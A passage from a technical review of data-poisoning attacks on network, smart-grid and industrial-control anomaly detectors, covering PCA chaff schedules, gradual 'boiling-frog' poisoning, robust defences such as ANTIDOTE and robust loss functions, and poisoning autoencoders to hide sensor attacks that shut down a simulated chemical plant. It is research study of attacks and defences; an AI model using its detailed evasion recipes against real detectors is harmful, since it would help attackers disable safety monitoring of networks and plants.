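where α is usually the link's average volume. With θ = 1.5, the attacker adds 8 units when the link is 4 units above average, 27 units when it is 9 above, and nothing when it is below average. Much of the chaff therefore goes out in large bursts. The timing helps too. The variance of *x* + *a* is the variance of *x* plus the variance of *a* plus twice their covariance. The covariance is zero for random chaff, but positive for chaff that arrives when traffic is already high.

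A globally informed attacker knows the volume on every link, including future volumes, and can add chaff anywhere in the network. Ideally, this attacker would choose the chaff that lets the largest possible flood escape detection, within a limit on the total chaff added. Nelson could not solve that problem exactly and replaced it with the simpler problem of choosing a table of chaff *A*, with no negative entries and a total of at most θ, that makes ‖(*Y* + *A*)*R*‖ as large as possible. This amounts to maximising the variation along the target flow's route.

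The solution puts all the chaff on the links that the target flow uses. An attacker gains nothing by poisoning a larger flow that shares only some of those links. However, the simplification assumes that traffic varies equally along all the normal components. Nelson acknowledges that this is untrue of real networks, so a better attack may exist. No real attacker could know future traffic on every link, but Nelson included this case to estimate the most damage that added variance could do.

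### One week of poisoning

Nelson tested the attacks on Abilene traffic recorded in 2004. The network then had 12 points of presence, which gives 144 flows, and each week contained 2,016 five-minute intervals. Nelson trained the detector on one week in August with chaff added along one flow, then tested it by simulating a flood along that flow in each interval of the next week. Repeating this for each flow gave 290,304 simulated floods at each level of chaff.

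Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. When attackers added enough chaff to raise the average traffic on the target flow's links by 10%, the false negative rate rose to 28% for the locally informed attacker and 38% for the globally informed one. The uninformed attacker was the least successful of the three. With 30% extra traffic, the globally informed attacker evaded detection more than 90% of the time.

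Choosing a different threshold would not have solved the problem. Nelson tried the full range of thresholds against Add-More-If-Bigger chaff. With 10% extra traffic, every threshold gave a much worse balance between missed floods and false alarms than before the poisoning. At 20%, the detector did little better than guessing.

Earlier and later accounts give slightly different figures. The 2008 abstract by Rubinstein and colleagues reports that the same 10% of extra traffic raised the false negative rate from 4% to 24%, and that 4% extra was enough to double it. The abstract states the Add-More-If-Bigger rule without the cut-off at the average, which may explain part of the difference. Rubinstein's *Secure Learning and Learning for Security* (2010) reports a sevenfold increase.

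The 10% is a share of all the traffic on a link, so the target flow can grow by much more than 10%. If a flow makes up 5% of the traffic on its links, adding 10% to the traffic on those links triples the flow. An operator who measured every flow could easily spot that, but the detector is meant for operators who measure only links.

Nelson chose those two weeks in August because the detector missed the fewest floods in them, which favoured the detector. However, Nelson describes self-filtering only for attacks that last several weeks, and it would make a one-week attack much harder. In the two-link example, a burst of 35 units is more than ten times the clean detector's threshold, so self-filtering would remove every burst from the training data.

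### Poisoning over several weeks

An attacker can get past self-filtering by starting with smaller chaff. In the two-link example, suppose the attacker sends 2 extra units on link 2 in half of the intervals during the first week, then increases the amount by 80% each week. The clean detector flags about 9% of this chaff. Retraining on the rest raises the variance on link 2, and the threshold rises with it. The detector flags about 5% of the chaff in the second week and less than 1% in the fourth. By the fifth week, the chaff has reached 21 units and adds a variance of 110, the same as the bursts of 35 units, and the next retraining flips the component. This method requires more traffic than the bursts did, averaging 10.5 units of chaff per interval in the final week instead of 3.5.

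Nelson tested boiling-frog attacks of this kind on simulated traffic, against a detector that used self-filtering. The chaff followed the Add-More-If-Bigger rule and grew by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. The false negative rate was above 50% after ten weeks of poisoning at 2% growth, reached 50% after three weeks at 5%, and passed 70% within three weeks at 15%. The detector rejected about 5% of the chaff at the three slower growth rates. At 15%, it rejected more at first, but the share fell to about 5% after about a month.

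A one-week attack needed about 18% extra traffic (chaff) to reach a false negative rate of 50%. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009) states that boiling-frog attacks "significantly reduce chaff volume". Whether that is true depends on which of Nelson's two definitions of 5% weekly growth is used. Nelson describes the attack as increasing the amount of chaff by 5% a week, but in the results, the average traffic on the attacked links grows at that rate.

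The second definition gives the following volumes, where 100% is the traffic that the links would normally carry in a week:

| Attack | Extra traffic in the final week | Total extra traffic | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 18% | 18% | 50% |
| 5% growth for three weeks | 16% | 31% | 50% |
| 15% growth for three weeks | 52% | 99% | over 70% |
| 2% growth for ten weeks | 22% | 117% | over 50% |

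On these figures, the three-week attack at 5% growth sends about an eighth less chaff in its final week than the one-week attack, but about 70% more in total. It is harder to notice because traffic never rises by more than 5% from one week to the next, compared with a jump of 18% in the one-week attack. The attack at 2% growth is harder still to notice, but uses more than six times as much chaff as the one-week attack.

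The false negative rates broadly follow the amount of extra traffic in the final week. This makes sense because the detector trains only on the previous week, which excludes older chaff.

Under the first definition, the chaff would start at 5% of normal traffic and itself grow by 5% a week, so the three-week total would be about 16%, slightly less than 18%. But the final week would then contain only 5.5% extra traffic, which seems too little to hide half of all floods when 10% hid only 28% in the one-week test. The comparison is rough under either definition, because the one-week attacks used real traffic and the longer ones did not.

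Nelson writes that an attack with moderate growth goes undetected, but at a 5% rejection rate the detector still raises some alarms. Add-More-If-Bigger sends chaff only when traffic is above average. If that is about half the time, and the detector flags 5% of those intervals, the operator sees about 50 alarms a week. Whether these stand out depends on how many alarms the operator normally gets.

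### How well PCA works without an attacker

Nelson used simulated traffic for the longer attacks because the real data changed too much. Over the six months of Abilene recordings, the PCA detector often performed poorly from one week to the next even without poisoning. Each simulated flow had fixed daily and weekly cycles, random noise and occasional surges, but no long-term change. Nelson argues that if PCA can be poisoned under these ideal conditions, it can probably be poisoned under realistic ones.

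That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the same schedules would work. Ordinary growth could hide a 5% weekly increase from the operator, but a surge in another flow could add enough variance to push the attacker's direction out of the normal subspace. An attacker also has less reason to spend weeks poisoning a detector that already misses many floods.

The test floods were also artificial. Nelson gave every flood the same volume, 1.5 times the level at which Lakhina and colleagues had judged an Abilene anomaly important. But a volume that is extreme for a small flow may be ordinary for a large one. To estimate false positives, Nelson counted alarms only in intervals where traffic stayed close to a smoothed trend. This excluded harmless but unusual traffic, which is the most likely to cause false alarms. These choices matter less for comparing clean and poisoned detectors than for predicting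 how either would perform on a live network.

Other researchers had already found PCA difficult to use. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, applied it to a week of data from Abilene and from Geant, a European research backbone. They measured the mix of addresses and ports in the traffic instead of its volume. When they grouped Geant's traffic by the router where it entered, the false positive rate ranged from 3.1% to 15.8% as they varied the number of normal components between two and six. When they grouped traffic by incoming link, increasing the number of components from six to eight raised the rate from 9.2% to 31.6%. They inspected by hand only the intervals that had raised an alarm, so these rates are best read as the share of alarms that were false.

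They found no reliable way to choose the number of components. The three-standard-deviation rule that Lakhina and colleagues had used gave about three times the best achievable false positive rate in one Geant dataset, and in one Abilene dataset it selected no components. Another common method, which sets the cutoff where additional components stop capturing much variance, usually came within one or two of the best number, but an error of that size could still cause many false alarms.

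Brauckhoff, Salamatian and May (2009) got even worse results in *Applying PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*. They applied PCA to 28 measurements from a single link of SWITCH, a medium-sized internet provider. To detect 90% of the anomalies, they had to accept a false positive rate of 49%. They mainly blamed PCA's failure to account for how each reading depends on earlier ones. After they removed the daily and weekly patterns and subtracted a running average, the detector found more than 95% of anomalies with a false positive rate of 22%. The original method differs in that it compares many links across a network, but this study shows how much the results depend on how the data is prepared.

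Ringberg and colleagues also found a case in which an accident had the same effect as poisoning. On 15 November 2005, the Geant network suffered several severe outages. During one of them, 75 of the 77 incoming links carried no traffic, but the detector flagged fewer than 13% of the links. The outages had added so much variance to the data that PCA had included them in the normal subspace. This is useful evidence for the mechanism behind the attacks because it happened in real network traffic.

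Brauckhoff and colleagues argue that such contamination affects any detector that works by prediction, not just PCA, because the detector fails when it learns to predict the anomalies. Ringberg and colleagues recommend removing large anomalies before computing the components, but warn that medium-sized ones could pass a coarse filter and still distort the model. A careful attacker would keep chaff within that range. Rubinstein and colleagues developed an alternative, Antidote, which changes how the detector computes its components and threshold so that extreme readings influence them less.

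## Do robust statistics stop the poisoning?

Robust statistics are estimation methods whose results change little when part of the data is corrupted. The simplest is the median, the middle value of a sorted list. Suppose an attacker can set 10% of the one-minute counts in the example server's training window to any value. Setting them all to 10,000 raises the mean from 200 to 1,180, but the median only from 200 to about 203. The median depends on how many counts lie above it, not on how far above, so setting them to 260 would raise the median by the same amount.

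The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest fraction of corrupted data that lets an attacker move it arbitrarily far. A single bad value can move the mean that far, so its breakdown point is effectively zero. The median has a breakdown point of 50%, because as long as good values outnumber bad ones, the middle value stays within the range of the good ones.

The median absolute deviation (MAD) applies the same idea to spread. It is the median distance from the median:

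MAD = median(|*x*ᵢ − median(*x*)|).

Half of the server's clean counts lie within 13.5 requests of the median, so the MAD is 13.5. For data that follow a bell curve, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation, which is 20 here. *XFED* (2026), a study of poisoning when many devices train a shared model, notes that the MAD also has a breakdown point of 50%. It cites a common rule that a value is an outlier if it is more than 3.5 scaled MADs from the median, which is 70 requests for this server.

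In the two-link example, bursts of 35 units in 10% of intervals raised the standard deviation on link 2 from 1 to 10.5, just above the 10 on link 1, and the principal component switched to link 2. The same chaff raises the scaled MAD on link 2 only from 1 to about 1.1, while link 1 stays at 10. The direction with the largest MAD is therefore only about 12 degrees from link 1. If a detector uses that direction, a flood of 50 units on link 2 still adds about 49 units to the residual.

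### How ANTIDOTE works

ANTIDOTE, the detector that Rubinstein and colleagues proposed, replaces all three of the PCA detector's estimates from training data: the centre, the principal components and the threshold.

It uses the spatial median as the centre, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the readings. The mean minimises the total squared distance, which gives distant readings much more weight.

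For the components, it uses PCA-GRID, an algorithm that Croux and colleagues published in 2007. Linear algebra gives the direction of greatest variance exactly, but there is no such shortcut for the MAD, so PCA-GRID has to search:

1. Start with the direction of the first link as the best candidate.
2. Take each link in turn and test a set of evenly spaced angles between the best candidate and that link's direction. For each angle, project all the readings onto the resulting direction and compute their scaled MAD. Keep the direction with the largest value.
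3. Go through the links again, halving the range of angles on each pass.
4. Remove the variation along the chosen direction from the data, then repeat the search for the next component.

Computing a MAD for each link separately would be simpler, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that estimators which treat coordinates separately miss corruption in oblique directions. Chaff on a backbone is oblique in this sense because it changes the measurements on several links at once. On Abilene, a flow crosses 4.5 links on average.

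PCA-GRID's grid search only approximates the best direction, and Nelson stresses that the robustness comes from the median absolute deviation (MAD). Of the related search methods Nelson tried, PCA-GRID withstood the poisoning best.

The threshold needs replacing too, since the Q-statistic assumes that residuals follow a bell curve. On Abilene, very large residuals were more common than a bell curve predicts. With ordinary PCA the Q-statistic still gave a reasonable threshold, but with PCA-GRID it underestimated the spread of the residuals so badly that the detector would have flagged too much normal traffic.

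Chaff can also raise the Q-statistic's threshold without moving the component. In the two-link example, the 35-unit bursts would raise the threshold from 3.3 to about 35 units even if the component stayed on link 1.

ANTIDOTE instead fits a Laplace distribution to the squared residuals. This distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve. For a target false positive rate *q*, the threshold on the squared residual is

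*M* + *b* ln(1/(2*q*)),

where *M* is the median of the squared residuals and *b* is their MAD multiplied by a constant. For a rate of one in a thousand, this is *M* + 6.2*b*. If the centre and the component stay in place, the two-link chaff raises both *M* and *b* by about 30%. The threshold, measured in units of traffic, then rises by about 14%, whereas the Q-statistic's threshold becomes more than ten times as high.

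### Results against PCA

Nelson repeated the one-week poisoning tests on Abilene with ANTIDOTE. ANTIDOTE missed about half as many floods as PCA at every level of Add-More-If-Bigger chaff. PCA missed 28% of floods when chaff added 10% to the traffic, so ANTIDOTE would have missed roughly 14%. That is still almost four times the 3.67% that PCA missed without poisoning.

A stricter threshold alone could lower the miss rate, so Nelson also compared the detectors across all thresholds using the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen flood a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless interval. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. On clean data, ANTIDOTE's average AUC was slightly lower than PCA's. It was already higher at 5% chaff, and the gap widened as chaff increased. PCA's AUC approached 0.5 once chaff exceeded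 20%, while ANTIDOTE's stayed fairly stable.

At 10% chaff, ANTIDOTE had a higher AUC than PCA on most of the 144 flows, and both were close to 1 where PCA was ahead, so the average does not hide a group of badly protected flows. ANTIDOTE also removed a weakness that PCA had even without poisoning. Floods between Chicago and Los Angeles barely changed PCA's residual but substantially changed ANTIDOTE's. ANTIDOTE remained moderately exposed on only one flow, at the Washington site, where PCA was also weak.

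Robust statistics therefore make a detector only slightly worse on clean traffic, which matters to operators because most networks are probably not being poisoned in any given week.

Nelson also ran the boiling-frog schedules against ANTIDOTE on simulated traffic. When traffic on the attacked links grew by 1% or 2% a week, ANTIDOTE's false negative rate was still below 20% after ten weeks. At 2% growth, PCA's rate had passed 50% by then. On these slow schedules, ANTIDOTE rejected about 9% of the chaff and PCA about 5%.

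At 5% and 15% growth, ANTIDOTE's false negative rate peaked after a few weeks and then fell. The robust model stretched more slowly than the chaff grew, so ANTIDOTE came to reject most of the chaff, which then no longer affected the next model. PCA did not improve in this way. Its rejection rate stayed near 5% at 5% growth and fell to about 5% at 15% growth. But ANTIDOTE's later improvement only helps against an attacker who waits too long. An attacker who can estimate when the peak will come could launch the flood then.

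The slow schedules never produced such a fall. Their false negative rates rose gradually and seemed to level off eventually. The simulated traffic had no long-term trend, so these tests do not show how ANTIDOTE would perform on a network where legitimate traffic was growing as fast as the chaff.

### Chaff that suits the MAD

The globally informed attack was the most effective against PCA and the least effective against ANTIDOTE. The attacker chooses chaff to maximise variance, which ANTIDOTE does not measure, so the result shows only that an attack optimised for PCA transfers poorly to ANTIDOTE. An equally informed attacker who knew the detector was ANTIDOTE would choose different chaff.

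Nelson found that the uninformed attacker's random chaff remained as effective against ANTIDOTE, because shifting about half of the readings by the same amount splits the data into two groups, making it hard to tell which is normal. Other attacks that split the data this way might therefore work better.

In the two-link example, the robust method can be easier to fool than ordinary PCA. Suppose the attacker sends 18 extra units on link 2 in a random half of the intervals. The variance on link 2 rises to 82, still below the 100 on link 1, so ordinary PCA keeps its component on link 1 and still catches a flood of 50 units. The direction with the largest MAD, however, moves to about 75 degrees from link 1, close to link 2. Only about a quarter of a flood on link 2 then shows up in the residual, where it is hard to distinguish from the normal variation on link 1.

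The attack uses more chaff, averaging 9 units per interval compared with 3.5 for the bursts that fooled PCA. On Abilene, random chaff also did much less damage to ANTIDOTE than the better-informed schemes did to PCA. Even so, the example shows that replacing variance with the MAD changes which chaff works best and makes some chaff more effective.

The breakdown point does not rule out such attacks. It is the fraction of corrupted observations at which an estimate can move arbitrarily far, but an attacker usually needs to move it only a limited distance. If 45% of the server's counts are corrupted, still below the breakdown point, the median can rise by about 27 requests. The breakdown point also depends on how many observations are corrupted, not on how much traffic is added. Add-More-If-Bigger chaff could be present in about half of all intervals, though often in small amounts.

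This difference determines whether small biases accumulate over repeated retraining. Suppose an attacker supplies 10% of the observations as separate points, always placed just inside the threshold. The centre of a mean-based detector can eventually move by about 6.7 requests, the ceiling calculated earlier. The median moves by about 3 requests at the first retraining and then stops, because placing later chaff further out doesn't change it.

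But the example server's attacker can add requests to every one-minute count. On the first day of the eight-day attack, every count rises by 20, and so does the median. The detector accepts nearly all of these counts, and the next day's increase starts from the new median. After eight nights the median is near 360, as the mean is. Most of the requests are legitimate, but every count includes some of the attacker's, so there is no clean majority of counts to keep the median from shifting.

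Nelson left open what the worst-case attack on ANTIDOTE would be, but thought it unlikely that any poisoning strategy could completely defeat a detector built on robust estimates. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning* (2019) later derived an optimal attack on ordinary PCA for an adversary who can modify the whole dataset. No attack designed specifically for ANTIDOTE appears to have been published, so its advantage over PCA has been measured mostly against attacks designed for PCA.

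### Separating normal traffic from corruption

Another kind of robust PCA tries to remove the corruption from the data. It splits the table of readings *Y* into a regular part *L* and a corrupted part *S*, choosing the split that minimises

‖*L*‖\* + λ‖*S*‖₁, subject to *L* + *S* = *Y*.

The first term is small when a few patterns account for all of *L*, and the second is small when *S* has few large entries. The parameter λ sets how readily the method treats a reading as corrupted.

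*Robust PCA for Anomaly Detection in Cyber Networks* (2018) tested this method on network data containing a three-stage attack. Ordinary PCA missed the vast majority of attack packets in every stage. The robust version did better, but only after the researchers raised λ from its standard value of about 0.011 to 0.157 to optimise detection. Such tuning requires examples of attacks, which operators of anomaly detectors often lack. The experiment also did not test how well the method resists an attacker who deliberately corrupts its training data.

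*Bi-Level Poisoning Attack Model and Countermeasure for Appliance Consumption Data* (2021) applies the same split to poisoned sensor readings from smart homes. It describes robust PCA as computationally intensive and uses a faster approximation.

Both rely on the corruption being sparse, meaning it affects only a small part of the table. That assumption fits a few faulty sensors better than it fits a patient attacker. Chaff along a single flow always raises traffic on the same links together, so it forms the kind of simple pattern that belongs in *L*. If the attacker sends it in many intervals, the method may treat it as normal traffic.

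### Learned thresholds in smart grids

The most detailed later tests of robust estimators in an anomaly detector come from electricity metering. The detector looks for meters that report too little consumption, a common form of electricity theft. Each day it takes the readings from 200 homes in Texas and divides their harmonic mean, which gives more weight to small values, by their ordinary mean. This ratio is normally stable and falls when some meters under-report. The detector adds up how far the ratio has recently strayed outside a margin, and raises an alarm when the total crosses an upper or lower threshold.

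The detector learns its upper and lower thresholds from past data by fitting a constant to the totals. *Robust Anomaly based Attack Detection in Smart Grids under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Bhattacharjee, Islam and Abedzadeh, 2022) showed that under-reporting during training moves the two thresholds further apart. Under-reporting lowers the lower threshold directly. It also lowers the ratio that the detector expects at that time of year, so honest readings from the same months of another year look unusually high and raise the upper threshold. A thief who only under-reports can therefore also make over-reporting attacks harder to detect.

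How far each training point pulls a threshold depends on the loss function, which sets the penalty for a point that lies a distance *s* from the threshold. The pull is the derivative of the loss, known as the influence function:

| Loss function | Influence of a point at distance *s* |
|---|---|
| Squared error, as in the mean | Grows in proportion to *s* without limit |
| Absolute error, as in the median | Constant |
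| Huber | Grows up to a cutoff β, then stays constant |
| Cauchy | β²*s*/(β² + *s*²), which falls towards zero beyond β |
| Tukey biweight | *s*(1 − *s*²/β²)² up to the cutoff β, then zero |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained the detector on data from 2014 and 2015, with 20% to 70% of the meters under-reporting for three months. They measured the damage as the value of the electricity a thief could steal over 90 days without crossing the poisoned thresholds. In every comparison they reported, this value was no higher with Cauchy loss than with squared error, absolute error or Huber loss.

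With Cauchy loss, the average time between false alarms on clean data was about 45 days, compared with 364 for absolute error, squared error and the version of Huber loss that weights errors above and below the threshold differently. The researchers assign the value 364 when there is only one false alarm. ANTIDOTE had almost no such drawback on clean data, so how much robustness worsens performance there depends on the estimator and the data. Household consumption is irregular, and a loss function that ignores unusual points can set the thresholds too tight for ordinary behaviour.

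Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee (2024), in *On the Role of Re-Descending M-estimators in Resilient Anomaly Detection*, tried to reduce this drawback with Tukey loss. They also replaced the ordinary mean of the losses with a harmonic mean, because they argue that long poisoning biases the estimate whatever the loss function, as the effects of many poisoned points add up even though each may be small. In one example, 40% of meters under-reported by 200 watts for six months. The lower threshold was −0.32 with the ordinary mean and −0.23 with the harmonic mean, which leaves a thief less room to under-report without being detected.

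Their method allowed the smallest undetected losses after two, four and six months of poisoning. On clean training data it averaged 241 days between false alarms, compared with about 117 for Cauchy loss, 234 for Huber and 239 for absolute error. The improvement over Cauchy is substantial, but the other differences mean little because the test lasted only nine months, and an average gap of 241 days allows only about two alarms in that time.

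In both studies the poisoning was simpler than a determined attacker's might be because, as with ANTIDOTE, nobody designed it around the defence. The compromised meters under-reported by random amounts, without regard to the loss function. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also simulated an intruder on the utility's servers who altered the stored totals that had the greatest effect on the threshold, but the intruder chose those totals using the original detector's loss function.

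Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee (2025), in *Mitigating Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on CPS Anomaly Detection*, argue that Huber loss is best against weak poisoning and Cauchy loss against strong poisoning. In their weak example, 40% of meters under-report by 100 watts, and in their strong example, 50% under-report by 700 watts. They base the recommendation on the shape of the errors each attack produces, but acknowledge that an operator rarely knows in advance what kind of attack to expect.

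Robust loss functions offer little protection against weak poisoning, which is what a boiling-frog attacker would choose. These functions discount points that lie far from the current estimate, but barely discount those close to it. A point at a tenth of the loss function's cutoff has 98% as much influence under Tukey loss as under squared error, and about 99% as much under Cauchy loss. An attacker who keeps each step that small therefore keeps almost all of their influence. The 2022 and 2024 experiments learned the thresholds only once, from two years of data, so they did not measure how far a series of such steps could shift a detector that keeps retraining.

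## Are neural-network detectors harder to poison gradually?

For averaging detectors, an operator can use the ceiling ν/(1 − ν) to calculate how far poisoning can go. A neural network has thousands of adjustable numbers, called weights, and no comparable formula, so most of what researchers know about poisoning one comes from experiments. The first study of gradual poisoning in industrial control systems concluded that neural networks resist it well, but later papers from the same group found them much easier to poison.

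### How an autoencoder detector works

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a shorter list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from that list. Training on normal data adjusts the network's weights to rebuild that data as accurately as possible. The short list can't preserve every detail of every possible input, so the network relies on patterns that normal data share and usually rebuilds unusual inputs badly. The detector raises an alarm when the difference between the input and the rebuilt version, called the reconstruction error, is too large.

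PCA is a simple case of the same idea, because an autoencoder with only linear units and a squared-error penalty learns the same subspace. Nonlinear units let the network learn more complicated relationships, such as a pump that runs only while a tank is above a certain level. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) describes a small autoencoder that reads four signals over 20 time steps. It expands these 80 numbers to 160, compresses them to 53 and rebuilds the original 80, using 68,160 weights.

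To update the detector, the operator continues training from the current weights on a mixture of old and new data. Each training step changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If *E*(*x*) is the reconstruction error on an input *x*, one step on a poison point *p* changes the error on the attack *a* by about

−α ∇*E*(*a*) · ∇*E*(*p*),

where α is the step size and ∇*E*(*x*) lists how quickly the error on *x* changes with each weight. The poison helps the attacker if reducing the error on *p* also reduces the error on *a*. But both lists change after every step, and training goes through the data many times, with normal data also pulling on the weights. The effect of a poison point therefore depends on the whole course of training, whereas in a centroid detector it depends only on the point's position and weight.

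### Poisoning through a false sensor

The main experiments concern industrial control systems, in which small computers called controllers read sensors and operate pumps and valves. Moshe Kravchik and Asaf Shabtai of Ben-Gurion University began this work with the preprint *Can't Boil This Frog*. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) revised the attacks and tests, and the 2022 paper extended them.

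The attacker has taken over a sensor and wants to send a false reading that causes damage. For example, reporting a low water level in a full tank makes the controller keep filling it until it overflows. The detector would normally flag such a reading because it doesn't fit the other signals. The attacker therefore sends slightly false readings first, and the detector retrains on those it does not flag (self-filtering). The controller and the detector receive the same data, so the attacker can't send a false reading to the controller and a normal one to the detector.

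The 2021 and 2022 papers define the residual at each moment as the largest reconstruction error among all the signals. The detector raises an alarm only if the residual stays above a threshold τ throughout a window of recent readings:

min over the window of (max over the signals of |rebuilt value − actual value|) > τ.

The attacker therefore needs to bring only one residual in each window down to τ.

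Kravchik and colleagues (2021) assume that the attacker knows the network's weights, training method and retraining schedule. They consider this reasonable because state-sponsored groups commonly attack industrial systems. An attacker who doesn't know the schedule could space poison samples further apart than the longest likely gap between retrainings.

### Two ways to generate poison

A poison sample in these studies is a stretch of signal, usually at least one full cycle long. The detector processes overlapping sequences, so a single false reading appears in many of them and has to look plausible in each.

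The simpler method, interpolation, mixes the normal signal with the attack signal. The algorithm first tries a signal halfway between the two. If the detector flags it, the algorithm tries a smaller step. Otherwise, the algorithm adds the signal to the training data, retrains the detector and checks whether the full attack now passes. If it doesn't, the algorithm takes another step towards the attack from the last accepted signal. It stops when the attack passes or the steps become negligible.

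Back-gradient optimisation instead calculates which change to the poison would most reduce the error on the attack after training. The difficulty is that the poison affects this error only through the weights. By the chain rule, the gradient the attacker needs is

(∂*w*/∂*p*)ᵀ ∇*E*(*a*),

where *w* stands for the final weights. The matrix ∂*w*/∂*p* describes how those weights would change if the poison had been different, and the algorithm finds its effect by running training backwards:

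1. Start from the final weights and calculate how the error on the attack depends on them.
2. Undo the last training step to recover the weights before it.
3. Use second derivatives to work out how a change in the poison would have affected that step, and add this to a running total.
4. Repeat for earlier steps, then alter the poison in the direction that the total indicates.

If the detector flags the altered poison, the algorithm adds the last acceptable version to the training data and continues with smaller changes. Both methods also add clean data whenever the poisoned model raises alarms on normal signals, because the attack counts as successful only if normal operation triggers no alarms.

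In the 2021 tests, each iteration took 28 to 47 seconds for interpolation and 53 to 84 seconds for back-gradient optimisation. Kravchik and colleagues consider this too slow for real-time poisoning, but 300 iterations at the slowest rate would take only about seven hours, which would hardly hinder an attack on a detector that retrains every week.

### The 2020 experiments

Kravchik and Shabtai started with artificial waves ranging from −1 to 1, with a threshold of 0.2. When the network modelled 100 time steps at once, interpolation could hide a false reading up to 0.4 away from the true one. Larger attacks failed because either the poison or the normal signal set off an alarm. Reaching 0.4 took more poison samples than there were clean training samples, and the number needed grew almost in proportion to the size of the training set.

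The attacker did worse when the detector used short overlapping sequences, as industrial detectors commonly do. Neither algorithm could hide a significant attack at the top of the wave, where the false reading went beyond anything in the normal data. Attacks at the bottom of the wave were easier because the false reading, although wrong for that moment, stayed within the normal range.

Kravchik and Shabtai then used SWaT, a dataset from a small working water treatment plant at Singapore University of Technology and Design. It contains 51 measurements, recorded every second for seven days of normal operation and four days that include 36 attacks. They chose ten attacks with false sensor readings and modelled the affected sensor together with one related signal.

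Most of these attacks were far too large for the methods that had worked on artificial waves. On a scale where normal readings run from 0 to 1, the false readings lay 0.58 to 22.6 outside that range, so the researchers tested smaller versions. Six attacks still failed at 0.25 outside the range, and four succeeded at 0.35 to 0.55. One of those four needed no poison because its residual was already below the threshold, and it failed when the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.1. The other three needed only one or two poison samples, but failed when the network also modelled two more related signals.

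*Can't Boil This Frog* concluded that neural-network detectors that monitor physical processes resist poisoning better than those used for malware or images. It suggested that the strong relationships among physical signals make these detectors hard to manipulate. The network's small size may also have helped, because the attacker could not adjust its weights without also affecting its results on normal data.

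### The 2021 reversal

The 2021 paper tested seven of the same SWaT attacks and found poison for most of them:

| Readings in each sequence | Interpolation | Back-gradient optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 attacks, 1 to 11 samples | 6 of 7 attacks, 1 sample each |
| 10 | 6 of 7 attacks, 1 to 31 samples | 5 of 7 attacks, 1 to 9 samples |
| 20 | 6 of 7 attacks, 4 to 35 samples | 5 of 7 attacks, 5 to 21 samples |
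| 30 | 6 of 7 attacks, 5 to 39 samples | 4 of 7 attacks, 9 to 11 samples |

In 2020, modelling four signals stopped two attacks on a water-level sensor, even in their smaller versions. In 2021, with the same four signals and sequences of two readings, both attacks on that sensor succeeded after one or two poison samples. Modelling related signals is therefore not a reliable defence.

However, the 2020 study measured how far a false reading lay outside the normal range, while the 2021 study measured how far it lay from the true reading. The 2021 attacks shifted readings by 0.83 to 1.0 times the width of the normal range, so some of the false values could still lie within that range. The researchers recreated the attacks by altering recordings of normal operation, because SWaT doesn't record the true readings during an attack. Training also differed, since the 2021 detector first learned from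 the whole training set and then continued training from those weights.

The later results also don't show that poisoning could hide the largest attacks from 2020. Normal readings lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the last layer of the 2021 network can only produce values between −1 and 1, so no amount of poison can make the network reproduce a reading outside those limits. On artificial waves, Kravchik and colleagues found that an attacker with unlimited time could hide any attack that these limits allowed.

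It is unrealistic to assume that an attacker has unlimited time in a plant whose processes keep changing. When the clean training data was as long as ten poison samples, the attacker needed up to 85 poison samples to hide a false reading of 0.9. At that ratio, if the clean data covered one week, the attacker would have to falsify the sensor for more than eight weeks.

The detector was also easier to poison because its default threshold of 0.2 was higher than necessary. Kravchik and colleagues (2021) found that 0.05 would have caused no false alarms on SWaT under their detection method. With the default threshold, one or two samples were enough to hide an attack that slowly lowered a reported water level. At 0.1, the same attack failed for sequences of ten or more readings.

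Longer sequences generally made poisoning harder and reduced accuracy only slightly. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 0.846 with single readings and between 0.824 and 0.831 with sequences of 10 to 40. Running two detectors with different sequence lengths also made poisoning harder. On artificial waves, hiding an attack of size 0.5 took eight samples against one detector and five against the other, but 62 against both together.

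### Poisoning a running plant

All these tests used recorded or artificial signals, which do not react to the attacker. In a real plant, the poison also reaches the controllers, and their response changes other signals that the detector watches. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues studied this problem with Tennessee Eastman, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant with 41 measurements and 20 control loops.

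In one attack, a compromised sensor adds 7 units to the reported flow out of the separator vessel. The controller closes a valve in response, and liquid builds up behind it. When the false readings stop almost three hours later, the controller receives the true, low flow reading and opens the valve wide. Liquid rushes into the next vessel, which reaches its safety limit, and the plant shuts down. The cause is harder to find because the shutdown happens away from the compromised sensor, after its readings have returned to normal.

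Poison that hides such an attack has to disturb the plant without shutting it down too early. The researchers trained one model to predict how other signals would respond to each poison sample, and another to predict shutdowns. They sent poison only when the predicted chance of a shutdown was below 40%, and launched the attack only when it was above 80%. They used only interpolation because back-gradient optimisation was too unstable.

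All four attacks succeeded, after 4 to 11 poison samples. Without poisoning, the attacks set off between 73 and 349 alarms. After poisoning, three set off none, and the fourth set off alarms only just before the shutdown, too late to serve as a warning. But the attacker had first run hundreds or thousands of simulated attacks for each scenario. A real attacker could hardly practise on the plant itself, so they would need an accurate simulator.

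The 2022 paper also tested attackers with incomplete knowledge, using artificial waves. Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, gave limited protection. In the detailed results, the poison worked against the optimiser it was designed for in 16 settings. In 13 of these it also worked against the Momentum optimiser, and in nine against Adam. The paper's text gives lower success rates, 40% and 28%, because it counts 32 original successes rather than 16.

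Changing the type of network gave much more protection. Across 70 combinations of settings, poison designed for an autoencoder never hid the attack from a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns in a signal. The poison still reduced the convolutional network's residual by a similar amount, so more poison might have worked.

### Comparisons with PCA

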